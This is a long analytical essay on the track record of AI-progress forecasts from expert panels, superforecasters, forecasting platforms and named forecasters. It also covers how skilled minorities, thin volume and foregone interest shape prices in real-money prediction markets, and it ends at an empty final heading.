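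Before the 2024 results were in, Steinhardt compared the tournament's groups with a newer Metaculus forecast from August 2023. Each group had given a 95th percentile, a score it thought had only a 5% chance of being exceeded. Metaculus put the chance of exceeding the superforecasters' 95th percentile at about 25% on MATH and 50% on MMLU. For the experts' 95th percentile, it was about 15% and 30%. Steinhardt therefore ranked Metaculus first, tied with Steinhardt's own forecasts, then the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. The 2024 outcomes confirmed that the experts were ahead of the superforecasters.

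Experts had looked worse in 2021. That year, Hypermind forecasters predicted that models would score about 13% on MATH by June 2022, but the actual score was 50%. Steinhardt had thought even 13% was too optimistic, and he believed most other researchers expected still slower progress. Part of the improvement since then probably comes from greater effort. Steinhardt contrasts the opinions researchers gave in hallway conversations with the written, numerical forecasts they made in the tournament for small payments.

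A different platform might also have changed the ranking. A commenter who took part in both contests thought that Hypermind's traders were less informed and that its display of the current score pulled their forecasts down. The commenter skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. The experts' median on that question may therefore have lacked a forecast from the best-informed expert in the tournament.

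A benchmark score can depend on whether the rules allow tools. In August 2023 a paper reported that GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could run computer code. One commenter on Steinhardt's post argued that such tools did not count, while another found nothing in the Metaculus question that excluded them. If they counted, GPT-4 had already passed a forecast of 80% for 2024.

### Forecasts about AI in biology

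The institute also asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risks of AI models that know a lot of biology. The median respondent expected a model to match a top team of specialists on a test of laboratory problem-solving after 2030. The researchers then tested existing models and found that they already matched such a team, according to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. The respondents were therefore wrong about what models could already do, which anyone with access to the models and the test could have checked. Most of the experts had doctorates, and the Forecasting Research Institute explains that the superforecasters had earned their places in geopolitical tournaments, so neither group had been selected for knowledge of AI.

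In a later study, by contrast, forecasters overestimated how well people using AI would do. The non-profit organisation Active Site gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete a set of laboratory tasks and randomly chose which of them could use AI models as well as the internet. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. The median forecast was that 27% of the people with AI would complete the main tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

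The superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% without AI and 16% with it, while the virologists' medians were 30% and 40%. The groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Both groups expected a similar boost from AI, 8 percentage points for the superforecasters and 10 for the virologists. The virologists' larger mistake was overestimating how many beginners would succeed without AI.

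Both groups underestimated a test score and overestimated how much the models would help people in practice. A team that does well on benchmark milestones may therefore do badly on questions about what AI enables people to do, so an organiser should score the two kinds of question separately.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the institute started a larger panel, LEAP, which surveys experts and the public on new questions each month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. Of the experts, 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 worked at policy think tanks. The expert median thus gives more weight to people who study AI's effects than to people who build it.

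In the fourth wave, at the end of 2025, the two groups agreed on most questions, and where they differed, the experts usually expected more progress. The median expert predicted that the best model would score 14% in 2026 on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the panel expected. But a reader pointed out that the relevant set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the earlier leaders had solved one each, three different problems in all. A forecast of 14% amounted to about two problems, so the panel's error came from a few extra solutions.

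By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts did. The table gives medians from the fifth wave, which the institute published in February, and the eighth, which it ran in April and May.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench | 2030 | 2028 |
| AI succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours | 2030 | 2028 |
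| Longest task that AI completes 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 |

The ForecastBench question is about forecasting itself, so the superforecasters were arguably the specialists. Several AI systems had matched them by July 2026, earlier than both groups' median forecasts, although matching them is not the same as beating them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) stresses that many who gave early dates thought the milestone would mean little. One reason was that the benchmark tests AI systems every two weeks against fixed human forecasts from 2024, so one could eventually win by luck. A median date doesn't show whether forecasters expect a milestone early because they think the test is easy.

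The question about task length gives the clearest early check of the panel's forecasts. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes at a given success rate. The record at 80% success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The panel had expected roughly that much progress by the end of the year.

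Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December means doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) found that horizons at 50% success were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the 80% horizon grew at that pace, it would reach about 7.5 hours by the end of the year. METR published that rate after the survey, so the panel could not have used it. Still, both groups forecast a much slower rise than that trend now suggests, and their forecasts were nearly identical, so the experts had no edge on this question.

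The panel's superforecasters have moved towards its experts in their long-range answers. In 2025 and again in 2026, the institute asked how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is a technology of the century such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. This could mean that the experts had been right earlier, or that both groups reacted to the same news and the superforecasters had further to move.

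Some of the panel's questions will never have a clear outcome. The AGI question is when more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists, so the panelists are forecasting their own future opinions. The tournament has a similar question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, a much wider relative gap than on any of the four resolved questions.

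In the second wave, in August and September 2025, participants estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, that the company's AI had found (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The institute can now compare how much probability each group gave to such a milestone. Scoring the 63 computer scientists separately from the 60 economists would test technical knowledge better than comparing all the experts with the superforecasters.

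## Open surveys, forecasting platforms and named forecasters on AI

Researchers chose the members of the expert panels, but anyone can enter an open survey or post on a forecasting website, and a few people publish predictions about AI under their own names. These forecasters' records help show whether particular individuals predict AI progress better than a crowd does. Hardly any of the questions they answered had a real-money market for comparison.

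### The survey on 2025

The website AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organisation, asked people to predict the state of AI on 31 December 2025. The survey had 421 respondents between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*).

Most respondents came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, according to Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results. About 73% reported some experience in AI, and four fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. The crowd therefore consisted largely of junior people who expected fast progress.

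RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning engineering problems on which a strong human solution scores 1. SWE-bench Verified consists of programming fixes, Cybench of hacking puzzles, and OSWorld of everyday computer tasks. Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The last column shows how many of those ranges contained it.

| Question | Known when the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges that contained it |
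|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

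The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. That puts the two medians at roughly 11% and 50%, and the combined median happened to fall near the outcome. If OpenAI had announced o3 after the survey closed, the same crowd's median would have been far too low.

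Outdated starting points explain part of the misses on Cybench and revenue. The survey listed the best Cybench score as 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. Respondents forecast 62%, which triples the odds from 35%. Tripling the odds from 45% gives 71%, which would have cut the miss from 20 points to 11. Many respondents also thought companies would hesitate to publish high hacking scores because those would attract scrutiny. For revenue, the survey used an OpenAI figure from August, but the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Respondents expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which from the correct base gives $22 billion, still far too low.

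The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its published risk ratings for its models. The median respondent gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Epoch AI counted all three as Yes. The Brier score on these questions is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. But in May the organisers had expected to drop the third question, because OpenAI had replaced the framework behind it. Without that question, the score would be 0.14, better than that baseline.

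People who expected human-level AI by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate on the benchmark questions. The average accuracy score was −0.014 for the early group and +0.059 for the late group (higher is better), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Some people expect human-level AI to come late because they think benchmarks measure it poorly, so they can still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly. An organiser choosing a team for benchmark questions therefore has little reason to select people by their timelines.

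### Metaculus and the Hypermind contest

Metaculus has a longer record on AI. An early analysis put its community's Brier score on yes/no AI questions at 0.237, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. Metaculus replied that this figure covered only a small subset of the questions, and that the score on all the resolved ones was 0.207, 17% better than that baseline.

The community did better on the 88 numeric questions. Its error was 44% lower than the error from spreading probability evenly over the allowed range (0.096 against 0.172). Metaculus calculated the numeric score by averaging the Brier score over every possible threshold, so the two kinds of score are roughly comparable, but the baselines are not equally hard to beat. When a question allows a very wide range, an even spread puts a lot of probability on absurd values, and extending the recent trend would be a harder baseline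 to beat. The AI questions also covered laws, export bans and the popularity of research fields, so neither score isolates skill at forecasting capabilities.

Metaculus also listed the AI Digest questions, but few people answered them. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows that in February 2025, fifteen forecasters expected 65.7% on FrontierMath, about 25 points above the outcome. Twelve expected 1.25 on RE-Bench, and eight expected revenue of $16.3 billion. The AI Digest survey's median was closer on both benchmarks and about as far off on revenue. The Metaculus forecasters had seen o3's jump and probably overreacted to it, as the survey's later respondents did to a lesser degree.

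In 2021, forecasters made the opposite mistake. In a Hypermind contest that Steinhardt had commissioned, they predicted a score of 13% on MATH, but the actual score was 50%. The starting score was about 7%, so they expected a rise of 0.7 in log-odds, and the actual rise was 2.6. The FrontierMath jump from 2% to 24% was about as large as the actual MATH rise, at 2.7.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, admits overlooking that low scores that look stuck may be about to climb quickly. Todd, who writes about AI progress, joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025 and forecast a top score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. Todd also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open math problem by December 2027, but AI did so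 more than a year before that date.

### Named forecasters and the 2026 survey

Two of the better-known people in the 2025 survey did very well. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third, and Peter Wildeford, who regularly ranks high in forecasting contests, came 14th. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also lists three of the project's staff among 413 ranked entrants, with Jonas Vollmer 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st.

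Cotra placed third by scoring better overall than most other participants, without accurate forecasts on most questions. In a review of the results, Cotra reports overestimating progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath and forecasting revenue of about $17 billion, which was hardly better than the median forecast.

The 2026 survey closed on 25 January, and the organisers can score it only after the year ends. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Cotra published forecasts for several of the same quantities on 14 January. The time horizons here are for 50% success.

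| Quantity at the end of 2026 | Cotra's median | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon measured by METR | 24 hours | up to 27 hours for public models (November) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks | 169 | 161 (August) |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic alone (July) |

Revenue will probably pass Cotra's median, as it passed nearly everyone's in 2025. The index allows a rare comparison with a market, although only a play-money one. In April, traders on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* put a 54% chance on a final score between 170 and 180, with a median of about 174. The index stood at 161 in August and was rising by 15 points a year, so at that rate it would reach about 167 by the end of December. Cotra's January forecast would then be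 more accurate than the market's April forecast, even though traders had three more months of information. A strong model released in the autumn could reverse the result.

### Extrapolating METR's time horizons

A forecaster who extrapolates METR's time horizons has to choose which trend to extend. Cotra notes that the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. The best model had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, so doubling every six and a half months would have given about eight hours by November 2026. METR reported 27 hours that month, measured on a new and harder set of tasks, which implies a doubling every 4.2 months since March 2025.

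Forecasters noticed the faster pace at different times. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* put the doubling time during 2025 at about 3.5 months. In the spring of 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cut the estimate from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. METR's later result implied 4.2 months. Todd had seen the faster trend in early 2025 but, unsure whether it would last, often forecast halfway between it and the slower one.

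Cotra's revision made the forecast worse, at least so far. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and in January Cotra forecast 24 because recent progress looked faster. Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra calls the January forecast much too conservative and guesses that the horizon will be over 100 hours by the end of the year. By November the measured figure was much closer to 24 than to 100. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks, the companies have stronger unreleased models, and Cotra doubted that METR could measure such long horizons at all. Cotra had joined METR by the time of the revision, so even someone at the organisation that makes the measurements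 can overreact to a single noisy one.

### How the AI Futures Project graded itself

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI might lead to superhuman systems in 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, though their median dates were somewhat later. The scenario contained enough numbers for them to check it afterwards.

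AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, the top SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $20 billion slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

The 65% depends on how the project combined its results. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while treating all 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the project preferred to average by category, which also gave lower figures. The time-horizon prediction has two grades because the published graph contained an error. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of the intended trajectory and 0.66 times the pace of the published one, which is the relevant figure for anyone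 who relied on the graph.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised the overall figure to between 70% and 90%. This may be partly because the update left out older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where SWE-bench had been a clear miss. The largest remaining error was on how many Americans name technology as the country's top problem. Todd, an outside judge, still rates AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts of the period, and notes that Anthropic's revenue rate in September 2026 was about $65 billion, against the scenario's $38 billion for the leading company.

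Progress then surprised the forecasters in the other direction, by being faster than they expected. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's contribution. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this implied AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

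The project's dates have moved accordingly, becoming later during 2025. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November all the authors concluded that AI able to replace a company's researchers would probably arrive in 2027. These revisions followed published measurements that traders can also read, so a team would have to respond to them faster or interpret them better to add information to a market price.

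### Skill or luck

In a survey with 421 entrants, someone will come third even if the rankings are pure luck. A repeat could also be luck, though that is much less likely. If the same 421 people entered two surveys ranked by pure luck, a given entrant's chance of finishing in the top 1% (the first four places) would be 4/421, or about 1 in 105, in either survey and about 1 in 11,000 in both. The chance that at least one of the 421 would do so in both is about 3.8%, or 1 in 27.

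If Cotra finished in the top four again, it would be good evidence of skill, since the chance of a second such finish by luck alone is 1 in 105. Failing to repeat it would be very weak evidence against skill. The AI Digest survey resolved only about ten questions, so the correlation between two surveys could be as low as 0.06, compared with 0.38 between seasons of the intelligence tournament. The table shows what to expect from someone who came third in the first survey, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

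| Correlation between the two surveys | Typical rank in the second survey | Chance of another top-four finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure luck) | 211th | 1.0% |
| 0.06 | about 185th | 1.4% |
| 0.38 | about 70th | 7% |

Even a forecaster with as much lasting skill as the tournament measured would finish outside the top four more than nine times out of ten. A better test would be to name a group before the next survey and compare its average rank with everyone else's.

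The staff of the AI Futures Project come closest to such a group. If rankings were luck and results were unrelated, three given entrants would all finish in the top 41 of 413 about once in 1,100 tries. But the three staff members' results were probably related, because colleagues who discuss AI every day share many views, and one good shared judgement could have raised all three. All three did well on Cybench and on public concern, for example. Their organisation also helped write the questions, which may have given them a head start.

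Nobody has been scored on two AI Digest surveys yet, so each forecaster's repeat results come from different kinds of forecast. In 2021, Kokotajlo wrote a blog post predicting the next five years of AI, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes as reading like a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of that period. Four years later, he finished in the top tenth of an AI Digest survey, which would happen by chance one time in ten. Steinhardt shared the Hypermind forecasters' pessimism in 2021, then roughly matched the Metaculus crowd on the next round of benchmarks. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project ranked first on RAND's forecasting platform before that survey. These records suggest some lasting skill, but they are too few and too different to measure it.

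### Which records reach the public

Most well-known forecasters became known because an earlier forecast turned out well. Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and few readers go back to the posts that failed, so Kokotajlo's post gives a biased picture of how well such posts do. His survey rank is a fairer test because he was already well known when he entered.

The survey's leaderboard is public, but people could choose whether to be named on it. Lifland stayed anonymous because he decided how the questions resolved and how to score them. The published ranks for the project's other staff cover only those who agreed to be named. Suppose ten people from one organisation entered and only the best three agreed to be named. The chance that at least three of the ten would finish in the top tenth by luck is about 7%, far more than 1 in 1,100. This problem disappears if the three agreed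 to be named before anyone knew the results. An organisation could avoid it by publishing a list of its entrants on the day the survey closes.

Publishing every forecast removes this kind of selection. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded all 69 predictions it made between 2018 and 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Because the predictions came without probabilities, nobody can tell whether a 48% hit rate is good. It would be poor if the forecasters had thought each event 80% likely, but excellent if they had thought each 20% likely.

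## Who sets the price in real-money markets

A survey median gives every participant equal weight, regardless of skill. A real-money market gives more influence to people who bet more, and people who bet badly run out of money. The price of an AI contract may therefore come from a handful of skilled traders. If so, a small expert team trying to beat the price is competing with a similarly small group.

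### The informed minority on Polymarket

*Prediction Market Accuracy*, a 2026 working paper by Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung, examines which traders make prices accurate. It covers 1.72 million Polymarket accounts, which traded about $13.76 billion between 2023 and 2025. Profit alone is a poor sign of skill, because one lucky bet on a long shot can outweigh years of bad ones, so the paper compares the direction of each account's trades with random trading.

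For example, an account might make 20 unrelated bets of equal size at 50 cents and win 15. If it had chosen Yes or No by coin toss each time, it would have won 15 or more about 2% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The Jerusalem Post reports that the researchers ran 10,000 random simulations and only 12% of the accounts with the biggest profits beat them. About 60% of the accounts that had merely been lucky lost money on a separate set of events.

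LeCompte reports in *Wisdom of a Few?* that skilled traders made up 3.1% of accounts, and market makers, who earn money by posting offers for others to accept, made up another 0.1%. Together they took over 30% of all profits. Gomez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that this small group reacts to news first and is mainly responsible for moving prices to the right level. The majority supplies most of the trading volume without improving accuracy, and its losses fund the minority's profits.

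With so many accounts, thousands would look skilled by luck, so it matters whether the same accounts look skilled again in a separate sample. Of those that looked skilled in the first sample, 44% did so again, compared with about 3% expected from luck alone. That result implies that at least 42% of the original group had real skill, even if every truly skilled account repeated. The researchers found a repeat rate of only roughly 10% for actively managed mutual funds.

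Akey, Grégoire and colleagues are more cautious. They studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. Monthly performance persisted only modestly, and they warn that even this may reflect which accounts stay in the sample. They also found that successful traders post offers and wait, while unsuccessful ones accept existing offers. If the bid on an AI contract is 34 cents and the ask is 40, a buyer who offers 34 cents and finds a seller pays six cents less than one who accepts the ask. Some of the measured skill may therefore be skill at trading rather than knowledge of AI.

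Fan and colleagues used a similar random-direction test on Polymarket's contracts about geopolitical conflicts, but they split each account's profit into a part from betting on whether an event would happen and a part from betting on when. Among accounts that had traded on at least five questions, they estimated that almost none had true skill at "whether" and 1.4% to 3.8% had it at "when". Recent buying by the skilled accounts also did not help predict events once the current price was known. This is consistent with the informed-minority study, because if skilled traders put their information into the price quickly, their recent trades would add nothing to it. The conflict questions also came from only 45 underlying stories, which gave traders few chances to demonstrate skill, and AI contracts would have the same problem.

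A different kind of account appears just before one event, bets on it and then goes dormant. Digital Today reports that the researchers found such accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as other traders did. Some may belong to people with inside information, such as employees of AI companies betting on their own releases, though someone who bets once on a favourite subject would show the same pattern. Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts and concluded that insider trading probably does not explain the largest winners.

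Trading on Kalshi in the 2024 US elections was just as concentrated. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, used the exchange's own records and found that people with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume. Their bets had no relation to the politics of where they lived. People who traded only once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris and had the worst returns. In the national race, Kalshi's daily prices had better Brier scores than the three main polling models, but that was a single outcome, and any forecaster who leaned towards Donald Trump would have scored well on it.

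### A price as a small team's forecast

A few people can set a market's price. By a standard result in economics, if traders have log utility (a particular, moderate attitude to risk), the price equals the average of their beliefs weighted by how much money each has. If 97 casual traders with $100 each think an AI milestone has a 30% chance, and three specialists with $10,000 each think it has a 60% chance, the plain average of their beliefs is 31%. The price is 53%, because the specialists hold three quarters of the money.

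Siemroth (2014) argues in *Why prediction markets work* that wealthier traders have more to gain from researching a question, so the traders with the most influence on the price also tend to be better informed.

Limits on betting weaken this effect. PredictIt, a US exchange, capped each trader at $850 per contract. In the example, the same cap would let the three specialists move the price only to 36%. Crane and Strumpf found that PredictIt's score in the 2024 presidential race fell between those of the uncapped markets and the polling models, which fits this explanation.

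When a dozen AI specialists tie with Polymarket, they may have matched a dozen anonymous specialists, so the tie does not show that a large crowd knows as much as specialists do. An organiser picks a team in advance and can ask its members for their reasons, while the skilled traders in a market choose for themselves which contracts to trade and do not explain their trades.

An organiser can partly check whether skilled traders set a price on Polymarket, because a public blockchain records the account behind every trade. The organiser could calculate what share of a contract's volume came from accounts that had passed a skill test on earlier contracts, then see whether the team's advantage shrinks as that share grows. Kalshi's public trade data do not identify users, so the same check would need the exchange's help.

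### What AI contracts trade, and how much

AI contracts on the two exchanges mostly concern release dates, which company tops the Arena leaderboard, or benchmark scores. Asterisk counted $25 million for all of them, which is tiny compared with the exchanges' total trading.

*Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) reports $28.4 billion of trading on Polymarket and $24.4 billion on Kalshi between January 2024 and March 2026. If Asterisk's figure covers a similar period, AI accounts for about 0.05% of the total. On Polymarket, sports, politics and cryptocurrency made up 92.4% of the volume, the next twelve subjects 6.0%, and everything else 1.6%.

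The typical Polymarket contract is thinly traded. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) gives a mean volume of $108,866 per contract but a median of $5,817. Someone with a ten-point edge who took one side of every trade in that median contract, at prices near 50 cents, would expect to earn at most about $1,200. Nobody could take every trade, so the actual reward would be much smaller. A specialist who charges for a day's research has little reason to do it for such a contract, although someone who already knows the answer might still trade on it.

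There is some evidence that thin markets are less accurate than good models. In 2024, Kalshi opened contracts on 24 US House races six days before the election. The contracts drew under $250,000 in total. According to Crane and Strumpf, FiveThirtyEight's polling model was more accurate on those races, with a Brier score of 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241, although Kalshi had been more accurate than the same model in the presidential and Senate races.

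*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026), by contrast, reports that Polymarket contracts with wider gaps between bid and ask had lower forecast errors, and attributes this to niche markets attracting informed specialists instead of casual bettors. Another explanation is that many niche contracts are about events that almost certainly won't happen, so nobody trades them and any low price scores well. A team that forecasts AI milestones should allow for the possibility that the few people trading a thin AI contract are ignorant, but also that they may be the best-informed people in the field.

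The second possibility is more likely when one company controls the outcome. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) analyzed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that informed trading moved prices more in contracts about a single name than in broad ones. "Will this company release its model by June?" is a single-name contract, while "Will any model reach 90%?" is broader. They also found that traders bet too heavily on Yes in markets that mostly settle No, which compensates market makers for their losses to better-informed traders. A team that always bet No on AI contracts for this reason would lose heavily in a year when milestones arrive early.

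None of these studies measures the accuracy of AI contracts as a group. Mancino and colleagues looked at the 1,000 busiest Polymarket contracts and could score 679 of them. They report that 515 were well calibrated a week before settlement, with an average gap of about 0.03 between price and outcome. But they sorted the contracts by the size of that gap, which partly explains why it is so small in this group. Across all 679 contracts, the average gap works out to about 0.155, and AI contracts are seldom as busy as these.

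### Calibration by subject and time to settlement

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* measures calibration with a slope. A slope of 1 means that a price can be taken at face value. A slope above 1 means that prices are too close to 50%, so the true log-odds are further from zero than those calculated from the price. A slope below 1 means that prices are too extreme. The paper reports the following slopes for Kalshi. The last column applies the slope for contracts more than a month from settlement to a price of 20%, ignoring any general lean towards Yes or No.

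| Subject | 12–24 hours before settlement | One week to one month | More than a month | Chance implied by a 20% price, more than a month out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 8% |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 8% |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 13% |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 13% |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 16% |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 21% |

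Prices more than a month out were too close to 50% in five of the six subjects. The average slope across finer groupings of the same trades rose from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 beyond a month. But event-level noise accounts for roughly half of the variation among the slopes.

The study has no separate category for AI. It places technology launches in an "Other" group, which holds 42.5% of the Polymarket contracts, and does not score that group. An organiser cannot safely apply another subject's slope to AI either, because the study's statistical model predicted missing cells of the table well but did badly at predicting a whole subject it had not seen. A price of 20% six months before a deadline implies a probability of about 8% if AI contracts behave like political ones, and about 21% if they behave like entertainment contracts.

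Forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI would progress. This is the error that matters most in AI, and a slope would not capture it either. If traders make the same error, AI contracts resolve Yes more often than their prices imply at every price level, which appears in the regression's intercept. Correcting AI prices with the slope alone could then lower a 20% price to 8% when the right figure was 30%.

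### What it costs to wait a year

The interest that traders give up limits the price of a distant contract and creates a range of beliefs at which nobody trades. For example, an AI contract that settles in a year might trade at 95 cents when a savings account pays 5% and the exchange pays no interest. In the account, 95 cents would grow to 99.75 cents, so buying Yes makes sense only for someone who thinks the milestone is more than 99.75% likely. A No share costs 5 cents, which would grow to 5.25 cents, so buying No makes sense only for someone who puts the chance below 94.75%.

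Anyone whose belief falls between those two figures does better with the savings account, so the price can stay at 95 cents even if every trader is 99% sure. A trader who thinks the chance is 95% should pay no more than 90.5 cents (0.95/1.05). The same calculation for other prices gives these ranges.

| Price today | Beliefs at which neither Yes nor No beats a 5% savings account |
|---|---|
| 5 cents | 0.25% to 5.25% |
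| 20 cents | 16% to 21% |
| 50 cents | 47.5% to 52.5% |
| 80 cents | 79% to 84% |
| 95 cents | 94.75% to 99.75% |

The range of probability estimates at which traders can't profit is always five points wide, but it lies mostly below the price when the price is low and mostly above it when the price is high. If everyone thinks a milestone has a 17% chance and the contract trades at 20 cents, nobody gains by pushing the price down. Prices therefore settle too close to 50 cents. Over two years the range widens to about ten points, not counting the bid-ask spread.

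Lionel Page and Robert Clemen found this pattern in 1,787 markets on the former exchange Intrade. According to Maresca's *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026), the bias they found was 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points for distant events. The cause is hard to isolate in real markets, because people also know less about an event that is two years away.

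Both big exchanges now pay interest on at least some open positions, Kalshi since October 2024 and Polymarket since September 2025. If the exchange in the example paid 4% interest and the price stayed near 95 cents, the range of beliefs at which nobody trades would shrink from five points to one, roughly 95% to 96%. But the exchanges pay interest on a position's current value, so a trader who buys at 50 cents earns interest on only half the original stake if the price falls to 25. Someone who would otherwise hold shares in AI companies may also want a return far above 4%.

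Too few long contracts have settled since then to measure the effect directly, so Maresca simulated it. Language models acted as traders and bet on events whose true probability Maresca knew. The markets settled in either four days or two years, with or without interest. The longer wait biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, compared with roughly 6 points in an earlier theory. Paying interest removed about 83% of the wait's effect on accuracy. It also raised the share of traders' wealth in the market from 17% to 62%, close to the 75% in four-day markets.

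The simulated traders behaved more rationally than people do, so the small bias may not carry over to Polymarket. The result on participation is probably more useful for AI contracts. Interest gives informed people less reason to avoid contracts on milestones a year away, but it doesn't make more people informed or raise the reward for researching a contract with only a few thousand dollars in trades.

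### Whether and when

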